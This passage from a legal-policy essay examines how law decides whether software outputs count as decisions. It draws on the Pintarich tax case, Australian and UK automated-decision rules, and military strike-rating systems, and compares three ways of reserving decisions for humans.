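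The same reasoning would be useful for decision-support systems in war. If commanders almost always approve strikes that software rates "not excessive", that rating is in practice the decision, even though a person signs the order.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered whether there can be a decision if nobody has made up their mind. Pintarich owed tax and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest, which it had discretion to do. An official entered information into a computer template, and the system produced a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 in full settlement. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The office then told him that he still owed interest because nobody had considered whether to cancel it.

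Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and give some outward sign of it, and that the letter was only the outward sign. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, warned that automated systems were challenging the expectation that a human mental process comes first, and that the law had to adapt.

The majority's approach keeps discretion for humans, but oddly, an agency can still automate it and then deny that the result was a decision. In this case, that denial hurt the person who had relied on the result. In war, similar reasoning could help an army argue that nobody had judged the deaths acceptable.

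Parliaments can avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Australian social security law already does this for decisions made by programs under the control of the head of the department. The official is then legally responsible for the decision, but may never have thought about the case. After Robodebt, the government consulted on a general framework for automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, a separate reform to privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, if those decisions could significantly affect people's rights or interests.

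Britain has moved towards permitting more automation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they inform people and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive information, such as health data. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a decision should still count as solely automated if a clerk approves it without reading it.

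### Three places to draw the line

Legislators can therefore reserve a decision for humans because its criterion is evaluative, because its effects are grave, or by requiring that a person take part in it. Section 35a comes closest to the first approach, Article 22 uses the second, and the Geneva text and Directive 3000.09 rely mainly on the third. The table applies simple versions of these approaches, without exceptions, to three decisions:

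| Decision | By type of criterion | By gravity of effect | By presence of a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software calculates a welfare debt of A$5,200 and sends the demand | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Software refuses a €10 refund because the complaint is not "reasonable" | Forbids it | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Software rates a strike "not excessive", and an officer approves it after 20 seconds | Forbids it, because software made the judgement | Forbids it, if the rating in effect decides the matter | Allows it |

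Keeping only evaluative judgements for humans does not prevent serious mistakes of fact, such as Robodebt's. Software could also mistake a satellite dish for a radar and send a missile at it without making any evaluative judgement.

Officials can also change the criterion so that a decision no longer requires human judgment. If a legislature replaces "reasonable efforts to find work" with "ten applications a month", individual cases no longer require evaluation, and software may decide them. That may be acceptable if the legislature debates the number in public and voters can object to it. An army cannot do the same with proportionality, because it cannot replace the word "excessive" in a treaty that binds it.

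If the law reserved only decisions with grave effects for humans, software could still make evaluative judgements that each have a small effect. In a hypothetical case where the shop's software wrongly refuses 200,000 refunds of €10 a year, customers lose €2 million, although no single refusal significantly affects anyone. In war, the same rule would reserve for humans almost every attack that could kill someone, including firing a ship's gun at a missile that will arrive before anybody can decide. The states in Geneva would need an exception for such weapons and would probably base it on the type of target, since an incoming missile is plainly military.

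A rule that only requires a human to be present is the easiest to satisfy without changing how decisions are made. An army can put an officer in front of every screen and still give him too many targets to consider. A rule could also require at least ten minutes for each strike, and investigators could check the time, but automation bias may lead an officer to approve a bad recommendation even then. Words such as "meaningful" and "appropriate" require more than presence, but investigators then have to judge how much thought was enough.
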